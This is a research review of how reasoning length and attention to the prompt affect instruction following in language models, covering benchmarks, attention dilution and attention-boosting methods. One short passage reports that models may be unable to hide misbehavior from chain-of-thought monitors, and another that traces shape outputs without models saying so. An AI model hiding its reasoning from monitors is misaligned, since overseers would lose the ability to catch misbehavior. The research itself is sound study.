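The crudest way to make a model reason longer is to ask it in the prompt to think step by step. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues) tests this on IFEval and ComplexBench, a benchmark whose instructions combine several dependent constraints. The table gives the average share of constraints satisfied for six of the models tested.

| Model | IFEval, no reasoning (%) | IFEval, reasoning (%) | ComplexBench, no reasoning (%) | ComplexBench, reasoning (%) |
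|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |

On IFEval, compliance fell in 12 of the 13 models with published scores, all except Mixtral-8x7B. On ComplexBench, it fell in every model. The version Li, Yu and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 covers more than 20 models and reports the same overall result. But the drop in compliance was almost unrelated to the number of reasoning tokens, so these results are mostly about whether a model reasons at all.

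The researchers read all 541 IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to find out what went wrong. They describe two ways reasoning helps and two ways it hurts, with examples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- Reasoning helps with structure. One prompt asked for the name of a fashion company and told the model to repeat the request first. The model skipped the repetition when it answered directly and included it when it reasoned.
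- Reasoning helps with exact wording. A cover letter had to end with "Call me at" and a phone number. The model added a period when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it noted that nothing could follow the number and left the period out.
- Reasoning can distract from simple rules. A prompt for a hotel advertisement banned commas and asked the model to repeat the request. The model obeyed both rules when it answered directly but used a comma when it reasoned.
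- Reasoning can add material that breaks a rule. A prompt asked for a haiku in Italian without commas, and the model failed only when it reasoned.

Neither failure looks like an instruction fading over a long trace. In the hotel example, the reasoning is only five sentences long and ends with a reminder to avoid commas. The model then copies one more sentence of the request than it did when answering directly, and that sentence contains a comma.

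In the other failure, the haiku has no commas, but the English reasoning before it does. Li, Yu and colleagues say their scores are based on answers, yet they counted this case as a violation, so they may sometimes have checked the reasoning as well. If they often did, ordinary prose in the reasoning would have broken many comma bans and lowercase rules, and the drops in the table would then overstate the harm to the answers.

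Li, Yu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3, which scored 85.2% on IFEval, with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83.3%. They acknowledge that the models differ in training as well as in reasoning. In prompted comparisons, models may also reason without being asked. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that keep reasoning in their visible responses after being prompted not to. If the direct answers contain some reasoning too, a prompted comparison will understate the effect of reasoning.

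### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

A same-weights comparison tests one model with its reasoning switched on and off, so training differences can't explain the result. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval this way on five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. A signal in the prompt template turned reasoning on or off, and the task wording stayed the same. Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning trace and scored only the main response.

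The table shows the share of prompts where the response satisfied every constraint. The last two columns show how many prompts switched from fail to pass, or from pass to fail, when reasoning was on.

| Model | Off (%) | On (%) | Change (points) | Fail to pass (%) | Pass to fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
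| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | −0.55 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | −2.22 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | +1.48 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

The average changes are small. Even Qwen3-1.7B, which lost the most, began complying on about 45 prompts when it reasoned and stopped complying on about 64. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The main evidence for a real loss in Qwen3 is that all five of its models got worse. None of the Hunyuan models got worse overall.

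Between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between complying and not complying in each Qwen3 model. Almost any change to how a model writes its response could flip some borderline cases, so this alone doesn't show that reasoning has a particular effect. The kinds of constraint that gained or lost compliance are more informative.

Senthil Kumar found that compliance tended to improve on five types of constraint, and calls them Planning constraints: the number of words, highlighted sections or placeholders, how often a letter appears, and the first word of a given paragraph. All five involve counting or coordinating parts of the response, which a model can work out in its trace.

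Nine types consistently lost, and Senthil Kumar calls these Precision constraints. They are:

- writing in all capitals, all lowercase or a named language
- using no commas
- wrapping the response in quotation marks
- ending with an exact phrase
- adding a postscript
- repeating the prompt
- giving two separate responses

The other 11 types, including forbidden words and JSON, did not consistently improve or worsen. Across the Qwen3 models, scores rose 5.3 points on Planning constraints and fell 8.5 points on Precision constraints.

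Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the difference between the groups in Qwen3 is partly a result of the sorting. The Hunyuan models provide a fairer test because their results weren't used to sort the constraints. In all four Hunyuan models, compliance with reasoning rose for Planning constraints (by 10.6 to 20.1 points) and fell for Precision constraints (by 5.3 to 9.6 points). The difference therefore seems real, although the overall effect of reasoning depends on the model and on how many constraints of each kind a benchmark includes.

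Distance from the prompt explains only some of this pattern. It fits the drop in compliance with closing phrases, which come last. But distance should weaken a ban on certain words just as it weakens a ban on commas, and word bans showed no consistent loss. Distance also can't explain why compliance with counting constraints improved, unless the benefit of planning outweighs the harm from distance.

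#### Longer answers account for much of the loss

Reasoning sometimes makes the main response longer, which creates more chances to break a rule. Median length hardly changed except in Qwen3-1.7B, where it grew by 16 words. Mean length grew by 11 to 67 words, so a minority of responses must have become much longer.

When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of responses whose word counts were within 20% of each other, the loss on Precision constraints shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8, while the gain on Planning constraints was still 3.6 points. This suggests that much of the harm comes from longer responses. That is the exposure effect, but in the answer instead of the trace.

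However, matching by length may remove genuine failures along with the effect of length, because some failures change the length of the response. A response that leaves out the required repetition of the prompt, or gives one answer instead of two, will be shorter than one that complies, so matching removes many of these pairs. At the 20% threshold, it kept only 43% of the pairs.

Trace length correlated only weakly with compliance. Longer traces had slightly lower compliance on Planning constraints (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly higher compliance on Precision constraints (0.18). The Precision result is the opposite of what the distance view predicts, but both correlations come from comparing different prompts.

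#### Discussing a rule is no guarantee of following it

Senthil Kumar also split each trace into short windows and used a search-ranking model to score how closely each window matched the constraint. In roughly half of the traces, the best match was in the first third. In those traces, the model may have discussed the rule early and then written much more before answering, so the distance between the discussion and the answer could affect compliance.

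But close engagement with a rule didn't reliably lead to compliance. For Planning constraints, the match score had almost no correlation with success. The 39 cases that passed without reasoning and failed with it had the highest average score of any group. The trace and answer also diverged in Li, Yu and colleagues' fashion example, where the trace favored the name "Cipher" but the answer proposed "Thread".

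To test whether failures could also be traced to how the model read the prompt, Senthil Kumar took cases where the model met a constraint in one mode but not the other, and copied part of its internal state from the successful run into the failed one. The copied state came from when the model read the prompt, before it wrote anything. At least one such copy restored compliance in 52% of 156 Precision cases and 31% of 59 Planning cases.

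Those repairs suggest that many Precision failures depend on the model's state before the trace begins. However, the model wrote a new trace and response after each copy, and the copy may have shortened either one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the initial state causes failures by making the trace or response longer.

Other tests of Qwen3 found that reasoning helps. *IndicIFEval* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to 14 Indian languages, reports gains of about 5 to 8 points from switching reasoning on. Reasoning also narrowed the gap between English and the Indian languages at nearly every model size. It may help more in languages the model handles less well, though the two benchmarks may also differ in their mix of constraints.

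### Forcing a model to continue

Turning reasoning on and off compares some reasoning with none. Budget forcing can test whether more reasoning reduces compliance further. When the model tries to end its trace, the experimenter blocks the closing marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing as a way to improve performance.

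Fu and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue reasoning between two and eight times per problem on MathIF's 90 GSM8K problems. The share of individual constraints it satisfied fell steadily as the number of continuations rose. Since the model, prompts and problems stayed the same, differences in difficulty or training can't explain the fall. The experiment is therefore better evidence than MathIF's binned results that extra reasoning can harm compliance.

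The experiment is small, however. The 90 problems contain 180 constraints, so each point on the curve has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Every point uses the same problems, which cancels some of that error when comparing points. The experiment also uses one of the smallest models in MathIF and the easiest problems.

It is also unclear whether the added length or the word "Wait" lowers compliance. A model that tries to stop on a primary-school problem has probably finished its working. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so the model may doubt a correct answer, start over or begin repeating itself. Repetition could also push more outputs to the 16,384-token limit, where the script seems to check the unfinished trace. A useful control would insert the same amount of neutral text just before the closing marker. If compliance fell by as much, length would be the better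 explanation.

### Training with a limit on length

Fu and colleagues also continued training the same model with different limits on response length. They cut off any response that exceeded the limit and gave it no reward, which encouraged shorter reasoning. The table gives the results for all the limits, including the 1,000 and 8,000 token limits mentioned earlier.

| Limit in training | Whole prompts (%) | Prompts out of 420 | Single constraints (%) | Accuracy in mathematics (%) |
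|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 17.14 | 72 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 80 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 69 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 71 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 60 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

As the token limit rises, the score for single constraints falls at every step. The score for whole prompts rises slightly between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, although Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline.

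A score of about 17% on 420 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.6 points. Scores at the shortest and longest limits differ by 4.76 points, or 1.8 standard errors, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance. The differences between neighboring limits could easily be due to chance.

This calculation treats the scores as independent. Because every model answered the same prompts, the real uncertainty from sampling is probably smaller. However, the calculation omits random variation between training runs with the same limit, and each limit appears to have been used in only one run. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the gap comes from the limit.

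The comparison with the starting model may be evidence against the distance view. A limit of 8,000 tokens discourages the longest traces, so the training may well have shortened the model's reasoning. If it did, distance can't explain why compliance fell from 17.14% to 14.29%, and rewarding only correct answers would be a more likely cause. Measuring the length of the traces that each trained model wrote on MathIF would settle whether the reasoning got shorter.

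MathIF also includes L1-Qwen-1.5B-Exact, which was trained to reason to a requested length, and L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, which was trained to stay under one. Each satisfied all the constraints in 19.76% of prompts, compared with 14.52% for DeepScaler-1.5B-Preview, a model of the same size trained to solve mathematics problems. The L1 models' shorter reasoning may have helped, but their training also rewarded them for following an instruction about length, which might improve compliance however long the trace is.

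### Comparing each item with itself

Experimenters can partly control for difficulty without setting the length of the reasoning. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, had 95 models do 87 tasks based on real medical text, such as classifying a diagnosis or extracting details from a record. Each model did the tasks twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first. When they reasoned first, 82 of the models had a lower average score.

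For four of the models, they sorted the items in each task by the number of words in the reasoning and divided them into ten equal groups. Then they compared the scores with and without reasoning on the same items:

relative change = (score with reasoning − score without) ÷ score without

The loss relative to direct answers grew with trace length, from about 5% to about 15% for GPT-4o and from about 5% to about 22% for MeLLaMA-70B-chat, a medical model. Harder items alone should not produce this pattern, because direct answers should also do worse on those items, leaving the relative change about the same.

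The relative change is divided by the score without reasoning, so it grows when that score falls, but only slightly here. A loss of 3 points is 5% of a score of 60 and 6% of a score of 50, and Wu and colleagues report that scores without reasoning stayed fairly flat or fell much less than scores with it.

The models still chose how much to write, so a long trace may be a symptom of the model's confusion rather than its cause. For example, a model that misreads a medical record might write a long, confused trace and then give a wrong answer. Comparing answers to the same item with and without reasoning wouldn't rule this out, because the confusion arises only when the model reasons.

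These scores also measure whether the model understood the medical text, not whether it obeyed constraints. Li, Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison for instruction following and found almost no relationship with reasoning length. Applying the clinical design to MathIF would test instruction following over much longer reasoning traces, if researchers used models whose reasoning can be switched off.

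### Effort settings in more recent models

Many recent models have a reasoning effort setting with several levels, so researchers can vary how much a model reasons. IFBench, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, suits this question because it tests precise rules, such as putting a keyword in an exact place. It covers 58 kinds of constraint, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page.

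OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, complies more as its effort setting rises. It scores 64.3% at low effort, 70.9% at medium, 71.6% at high and 75.8% at extra-high. The high-effort score comes from *GPT-5.5 (high)* and the other three from *AI Model Comparison*, a third-party page. The figures probably originate with Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Two other sources credit it with similar scores, Ai2 (2026) for 75.9% at extra-high effort and Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 (low)* (2026) for 64.4% at low effort.

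The gain of about 11 points is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning generally makes models follow instructions less well. Distance from the instructions could still do some harm that the benefits of planning and checking outweigh. Scores differ by more than 11 points between some model families. Ai2 reports that leading Claude models score between 54.3% and 58.6%, while xAI's Grok 4.20 scores 82.9%. How developers train a model seems to matter more for these constraints than how long the model reasons.

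*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a more demanding skill, deciding which of several conflicting instructions has priority. GPT-5.4 scored 15.5% with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort. Two Claude models scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning, then recovered at medium and high effort. According to the paper, these models stop thinking aloud in their responses at low effort and reason in the trace instead. They may therefore still have been reasoning in the response when the setting was "none".

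These results may be weak evidence about very long traces. On the coding tasks, the median trace was only about 1,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 and the Claude models. Qwen 3.5-397B wrote about 7,000, mostly by drafting code and rechecking every instruction several times, usually without changing the final answer. This rechecking also repeats the instructions in recent text, so a 7,000-token trace may put the model no farther from its instructions than a short one.

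Longer reasoning does, however, seem to reduce compliance with instructions about the reasoning trace itself. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time. Compliance was higher in larger models and lower with more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and harder problems.

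OpenAI also reports that compliance in the reasoning trace drops quickly as models get more post-training and use more computation to answer. It regards the low scores as good for safety, because a model that can't control its reasoning may also be unable to hide misbehavior from people monitoring it.

Exposure alone could explain why compliance drops when reasoning is longer. Researchers could check this by comparing compliance in the first 1,000 tokens of low-effort and high-effort traces on the same problems. If compliance is already lower at high effort, neither exposure nor distance can explain that difference, because the extra text hasn't been written yet.

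## Is fading attention to the prompt the cause?

According to the distance view, models break rules because their attention to the prompt fades. For this to be true, attention to the constraint must fall, the fall must weaken the constraint's influence, and the weaker influence must cause the violations. Researchers have measured falling attention in several models, but they have much less evidence that the decline causes violations.

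### How attention works

A language model is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Before the model writes a token, each head compares a query (a list of numbers computed from the current position) with a key (a similar list for each token already in the text). The comparison gives each token a score, s. The head then turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) ÷ (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

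Here n is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The weights add up to one and determine how much each token contributes to the head's output.

Suppose an attention head gives three tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the model writes a fourth token with a score of 1, the first token's weight drops to 53%, although its score hasn't changed. Every new token reduces the weight of all the others. The attention share of a constraint is the total weight on its tokens. Dilution is the fall in the prompt's share as the model adds text.

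### Dilution in numbers

In the simplest case, a head gives every token the same score, so a constraint of m tokens gets a share of m ÷ n of the head's attention. The table shows this share for a 200-token prompt that includes a 50-token constraint. The last column shows how much higher the constraint's tokens would have to score than all other tokens to get half of the head's attention.

| Tokens generated | Tokens visible | Share with equal scores (%) | Score advantage needed for half |
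|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 16.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 0.5 | 5.3 |

To get the last column, suppose each constraint token scores a points more than every other token. The constraint's share is then

share = m × e^a ÷ (m × e^a + n − m)

This equals one half when the two parts of the denominator are equal, so

a = ln((n − m) ÷ m)

The logarithm makes the required advantage grow slowly. It rises by only 2.2 between 1,000 and 10,000 generated tokens.

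Trained models can produce much larger differences in score. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores that a head gives at one position. In Pythia-160m, the median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the first three layers afterward. A model with gaps that large could keep half of a head's attention on the constraint for far more than 10,000 tokens. Dilution reduces the constraint's share of attention, but training could teach a model to compensate.

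Measurements differ on whether models' attention to the prompt fades as the text grows. The curve that Yang and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 Medium has the shape expected from dilution when all tokens have equal attention scores. Li, Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's attention to the system prompt stayed nearly flat within a single reply.

### How fast the prompt fades inside a model

An attention head's weights show which tokens it reads, but not how much their content affects the result. Xiang therefore measured the prompt's effect on the model's internal state, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Xiang put the same text after two different prompts, such as one about rain in Paris and one about snow there, so any difference in the internal state over that text must come from the prompt.

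The main test used 400 pairs of prompts. Some pairs differed by one word, some were paraphrases or translations of each other, and some were unrelated sentences. The text after each pair came from Wikipedia. The difference in internal state shrank roughly as a power of t, the number of tokens since the prompt:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

A larger α means faster fading. Dilution with equal scores would make α approach 1. The table shows the average α for each model.

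| Model | First layer, trained | Last layer, trained | Last layer, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 | 0.55 | – |

In the deeper layers of trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At those rates, each tenfold increase in length reduces the difference to 20–28% of its previous size. The difference faded about as fast for two unrelated sentences as for two that differed by one word, so the rate depended little on how much the prompts differed.

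Fading is slower in deeper layers because they can also get information about the prompt indirectly, from later tokens that have absorbed it. Xiang calls this relay. In every layer after the first of an untrained Pythia-160m, relay carried 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the text. Training weakened relay, so trained models lost the prompt faster than untrained ones.

Dilution and relay together explain the fading in untrained networks well. Xiang has no comparable model for trained networks, where the rate of fading depends on what they learned. Different training might produce slower fading, so the training view remains possible.

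These results come from a setting very different from a reasoning trace. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, the texts run to about 2,000 tokens, and people wrote them independently of the prompts. The prompts were ordinary sentences, and the models were trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. A preliminary run with text that the model wrote itself gave similar rates, so the use of human-written text is less of a concern.

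The length limit matters more because the fading was slowing in most layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B when the measurements stopped at about 2,000 tokens. In those layers, α fell to 0.38–0.53 between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, so extending the earlier rate to a 10,000-token trace could exaggerate the loss.

### What the theorem proves

Xiang also proves a limit on how slowly the prompt can fade. For a model with L layers and two prompts of at most P tokens, followed by the same text,

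difference in the last layer ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L − 1) ÷ t

where C depends on the model but not on t or P. As t increases, the right-hand side eventually approaches zero. The prompt's effect on the next token therefore disappears in the end, provided the text in between stays the same.

The proof relies on dilution. If attention scores can differ only by a limited amount, a fixed number of prompt tokens can't keep a fixed share of attention as the text keeps growing. Relay slows the loss, but only by the logarithmic factor in the formula.

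The theorem requires a model to use softmax attention and normalize the input to each block of computation, as most current language models do. Attention scores must stay within fixed limits, which follows from the weights in these models. The internal values must also stay away from zero before normalization, which Xiang checked on the measured texts but did not prove for all texts. The proof doesn't cover models whose attention reaches back only a fixed number of tokens.

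The theorem gives no useful limit at the lengths anyone has measured. The constant C is so large that the bound becomes informative only when t is much greater than P × e^gap, where the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores. With a 200-token prompt and a gap of 17, that product is about 5 billion tokens. The theorem therefore can't predict whether a model will stop following an instruction after 8,000 tokens. Xiang treats the values of α in trained models as measurements, not as predictions of the theorem.

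### Constraint attention in successes and failures

None of this links attention to actual violations. Li, Yu and colleagues looked for such a link in the experiments where they had models answer the same prompts with and without reasoning. GPT-4o picked out the words of each constraint, and the researchers calculated a measure they call constraint attention:

constraint attention = total weight on the constraint's tokens ÷ number of those tokens

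They averaged constraint attention over all heads and layers for each token the model wrote, then compared the answer's average with and without reasoning. It was usually lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it fell further on prompts where reasoning had hurt compliance than on those where reasoning had helped. This gap was clearest in the early and middle layers.

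The overall fall in constraint attention is weak evidence about the cause, because the average weight per token drops automatically as the text gets longer. Halfway through a 300-token answer to a 200-token prompt, a head attends over 350 tokens, and equal scores would give each one 0.29% of the weight. If the model reasons for 300 tokens first, the head attends over 650 tokens at the same point in the answer, and each gets 0.15%. Constraint attention would nearly halve even if the model scored the constraint exactly as before, so only the difference between successes and failures is informative.

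Longer reasoning in the failures probably doesn't explain that contrast. The correlation between reasoning length and the effect of reasoning on compliance was 0.075 and 0.090 for the Qwen model on the two benchmarks, and −0.004 and 0.024 for the Llama model. The failures therefore don't seem to have come with longer reasoning, which suggests that something other than dilution lowered attention to the constraint.

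Li, Yu and colleagues also noticed that when reasoning helped, the model's attention to the constraint often rose again around the answer. The constraint was farther away by then than during the reasoning, so distance evidently didn't keep the model from attending to it again.

A single competing passage can also draw attention away from a constraint. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) examines a case in which a user's message conflicted with a system prompt that should have taken priority. The model's attention concentrated on the user's message, especially in later layers. In such a case, the content of the competing text matters more than its length.

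Even the contrast between successes and failures doesn't establish that low attention causes violations. It may, but a model that has already started to go wrong may also attend less to the constraint as a result. Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of influence. Xiang found that trained models put much of their attention on the first token and on punctuation in the prompt, even though these carry almost no information specific to that prompt.

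The study also tested only two small models. It compared their answers, because a run without reasoning has no trace. It therefore doesn't show whether attention to a constraint predicts violations inside a long trace.

### Attention to the prompt in code generation

Code generation tasks produce longer outputs than most instruction-following tests. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (Tian and Zhang, 2025) measured the share of last-layer attention that five code-writing models gave to the prompt, and found that it fell as the models wrote more code. A different method, based on how strongly the prompt affected the output, gave similar results.

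Tian and Zhang also found that programs that failed their tests were longer than programs that passed, by about 40% for easy and medium tasks and 96% for hard ones. They take this as a sign that dilution reduces accuracy. But sorting tasks into three levels controls only roughly for difficulty, and a model may write a long program because it has misunderstood the task.

To strengthen the prompt's influence, they had the model predict each token twice, once with the prompt and once with its key text masked. They then exaggerated the difference between the two sets of output scores:

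adjusted scores = ω × scores with the text + (1 − ω) × scores with the text masked

When ω is 1, nothing changes. A value of 1.25 gave consistent improvements. The largest was for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, whose solve rate on HumanEval's 164 Python problems rose from 75.6% to 88.5%.

That gain is partly because the researchers used the method only on tasks where the model's first program had failed a test, so it couldn't break a program that already worked. When they assumed no tests were available and applied it to every task, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points.

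Tian and Zhang argue that the method works by counteracting dilution. Their evidence is that it helped more with longer prompts, with a gain of 1.1 points for the shortest third of prompts and 11.7 for the longest third. But the models already solved 74.3% of the tasks with short prompts and 30.8% of those with long ones, so the long ones left far more room for improvement. A longer prompt also makes up a larger part of the text the model sees, which should slow the dilution of the prompt as a whole. Sorting the gains by program length would have been a better test, because the generated code dilutes the prompt.

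The method never touches the attention weights either. Its success shows that models often underuse the prompt when they write code, whatever the reason.

### Boosting attention to the instruction

Experimenters can test the attention account more directly by changing the model's attention scores. Adding b to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^b before the head rescales all the weights to add up to one. To cancel dilution, they can add ln(n ÷ P) to the score of every prompt token, where n is the number of visible tokens and P is the number of tokens in the prompt.

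Xiang boosted attention to the prompt in the trained Pythia-160m. The value of α in the last layer fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt faded much more slowly. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt, and α fell only to 0.53. This is good evidence that lost attention is a large part of why the prompt fades in this model. However, boosting attention to the prompt made the model 16.1% worse at predicting the text, by the standard measure. Half the boost lowered α to 0.48 and made prediction only 2.6% worse.

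Xiang then tried the half-strength boost on an actual instruction. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had to answer only in French and write 2,048 tokens. The boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, various boosts raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

As a side effect, the boost raised the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Some of this was filler, because the model had to keep writing after its story ended. Still, a model that discusses its instruction instead of doing the task is attending too much to the prompt.

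The comparison between growing and constant boosts is weaker evidence against the distance view than it first seems. Xiang ran eight-turn conversations in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model was supposed to keep answering in French. Without a boost, it answered in French throughout 78% of conversations. Growing boosts of two strengths raised this to 84% and 91%, and constant boosts of the same average size to 84% and 88%. With 32 conversations per condition, the gap between 91% and 88% is one conversation.

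The two kinds of boost were also nearly alike. Because the growing boost follows a logarithm, doubling the length of the text multiplied its effect on the weights by only 1.2, even at the higher setting. Telling the two apart would require much longer texts.

#### Boosts that depend on the current share

Some methods add the same amount to the instruction's scores throughout, such as InstABoost, which *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, instead adjust the boost to how much attention the instruction already gets. If its share is below a target, their method, SpotLight, adds

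boost = ln(target share ÷ current share)

to the scores of the instruction's tokens. With equal scores and a target of 10%, the 50-token constraint in the earlier example would need no boost after 100 generated tokens, because its share is still 16.7%. After 10,000 tokens, the method would multiply its weights by about 20 and raise its share from 0.5% to about 9%.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. On a version of IFEval that separates each prompt's task from its instructions, every model improved, and the average share of prompts with all instructions satisfied rose from 43% to 51%. In five-turn conversations, compliance fell by an average of 18.2% between the first turn and the last without SpotLight, and by 9.3% with it.

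The best evidence for the distance view from attention boosting is the smaller decline across turns, because the method helped most where the instruction was farthest away. But it also helped in single responses, where the model had written little text to dilute the instruction. Part of its effect therefore comes from making instructions stronger than they were at the start. Yang and colleagues' boost for GPT-2 Medium also strengthened instructions beyond their initial level. Venkateswaran and Contractor note that the responses in their tests weren't especially long.

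#### Too much attention

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, retested SpotLight on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with their own method, DIRECTER. At each token, DIRECTER strengthens the instruction's influence on the model. It keeps the change only if the token the model would now write had, without the boost, at least half the probability of the most likely token. The table shows results on IFEval and on GSM8K problems with a required answer format.

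| Method | IFEval prompts satisfied (%) | GSM8K, correct format (%) | GSM8K, correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| SpotLight, 30% target | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, 10% target | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

With a 30% target, SpotLight made the model follow the format almost perfectly but get most of the mathematics wrong. Attention weight given to the instruction is taken from everything else the model reads, including the problem. Kang and Kim treat 30% as SpotLight's standard setting, whereas Venkateswaran and Contractor report using 10%. This difference explains much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers.

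Kang and Kim also applied DIRECTER to random tokens in the prompt. On IFEval, the average of the whole-prompt and single-instruction scores rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when they boosted the instruction. Boosting random tokens thus produced about two-fifths of the gain from boosting the instruction, although some of those tokens may have belonged to the instruction.

All of these boosts can improve compliance whether or not fading attention caused the original failures. To tie the effect to distance, researchers would have to show that a boost helps little at the start of a long trace and much more near the end, which none of these experiments measured.

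### When the text carries the instruction

A model that regularly restates the constraint in its trace always has a copy nearby. Suppose it repeats the 50-token constraint once every 1,000 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, the original and its ten copies make up 5.4% of the visible text, compared with 0.5% for the original alone.

Xiang's theorem allows for this because it compares two prompts followed by the same text. When a model writes freely, different prompts lead to different texts, which can preserve the difference between the prompts. Xiang tested this with a simple classifier that predicted which of two prompts had produced a short window of generated text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the language of the prompt 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with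 50% by chance.

When Xiang put identical text after the two prompts, the effect of the language on the internal state faded about as fast as the effect of a single word. The language must therefore persist mainly through the text that follows the prompt. This helps explain why models follow instructions about language relatively well in their traces.

Whether a restated instruction controls the answer depends on how strongly the answer follows the trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They gave three models requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", and the models almost always included Einstein. They then inserted an instruction to avoid Einstein into the trace, with either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups misuse his name).

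The table shows how often the answer still included the expected item, averaged over 50 requests with 100 answers each.

| Model | Nothing inserted (%) | Absurd reason (%) | Plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The inserted sentence works much like a ban on a word, except that it appears in the trace instead of the prompt. All three models followed it in most cases, even when the reason made no sense. A constraint that a model restates in its own trace could therefore strongly affect the main response, however far back the prompt is.

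Hao and colleagues didn't measure how often models restate constraints on their own, or how the effect changes with the distance between the inserted sentence and the answer. Their instruction was also easy to follow, since leaving one name off a list takes a single decision, while a ban on commas has to be followed in every sentence.

A model can also break a rule it has just restated. In a hotel advertisement example from Li, Yu and colleagues, the reasoning ended with a reminder to avoid commas, but the answer still contained one.

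Tokens in the trace can also directly influence the reasoning long after they appear. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took the start of an existing trace, replaced only its first token, and measured the length of the rest. A token that usually begins longer reasoning made the rest longer, and one that usually begins shorter reasoning made it shorter. Blocking later tokens from attending to the first one substantially reduced this difference.

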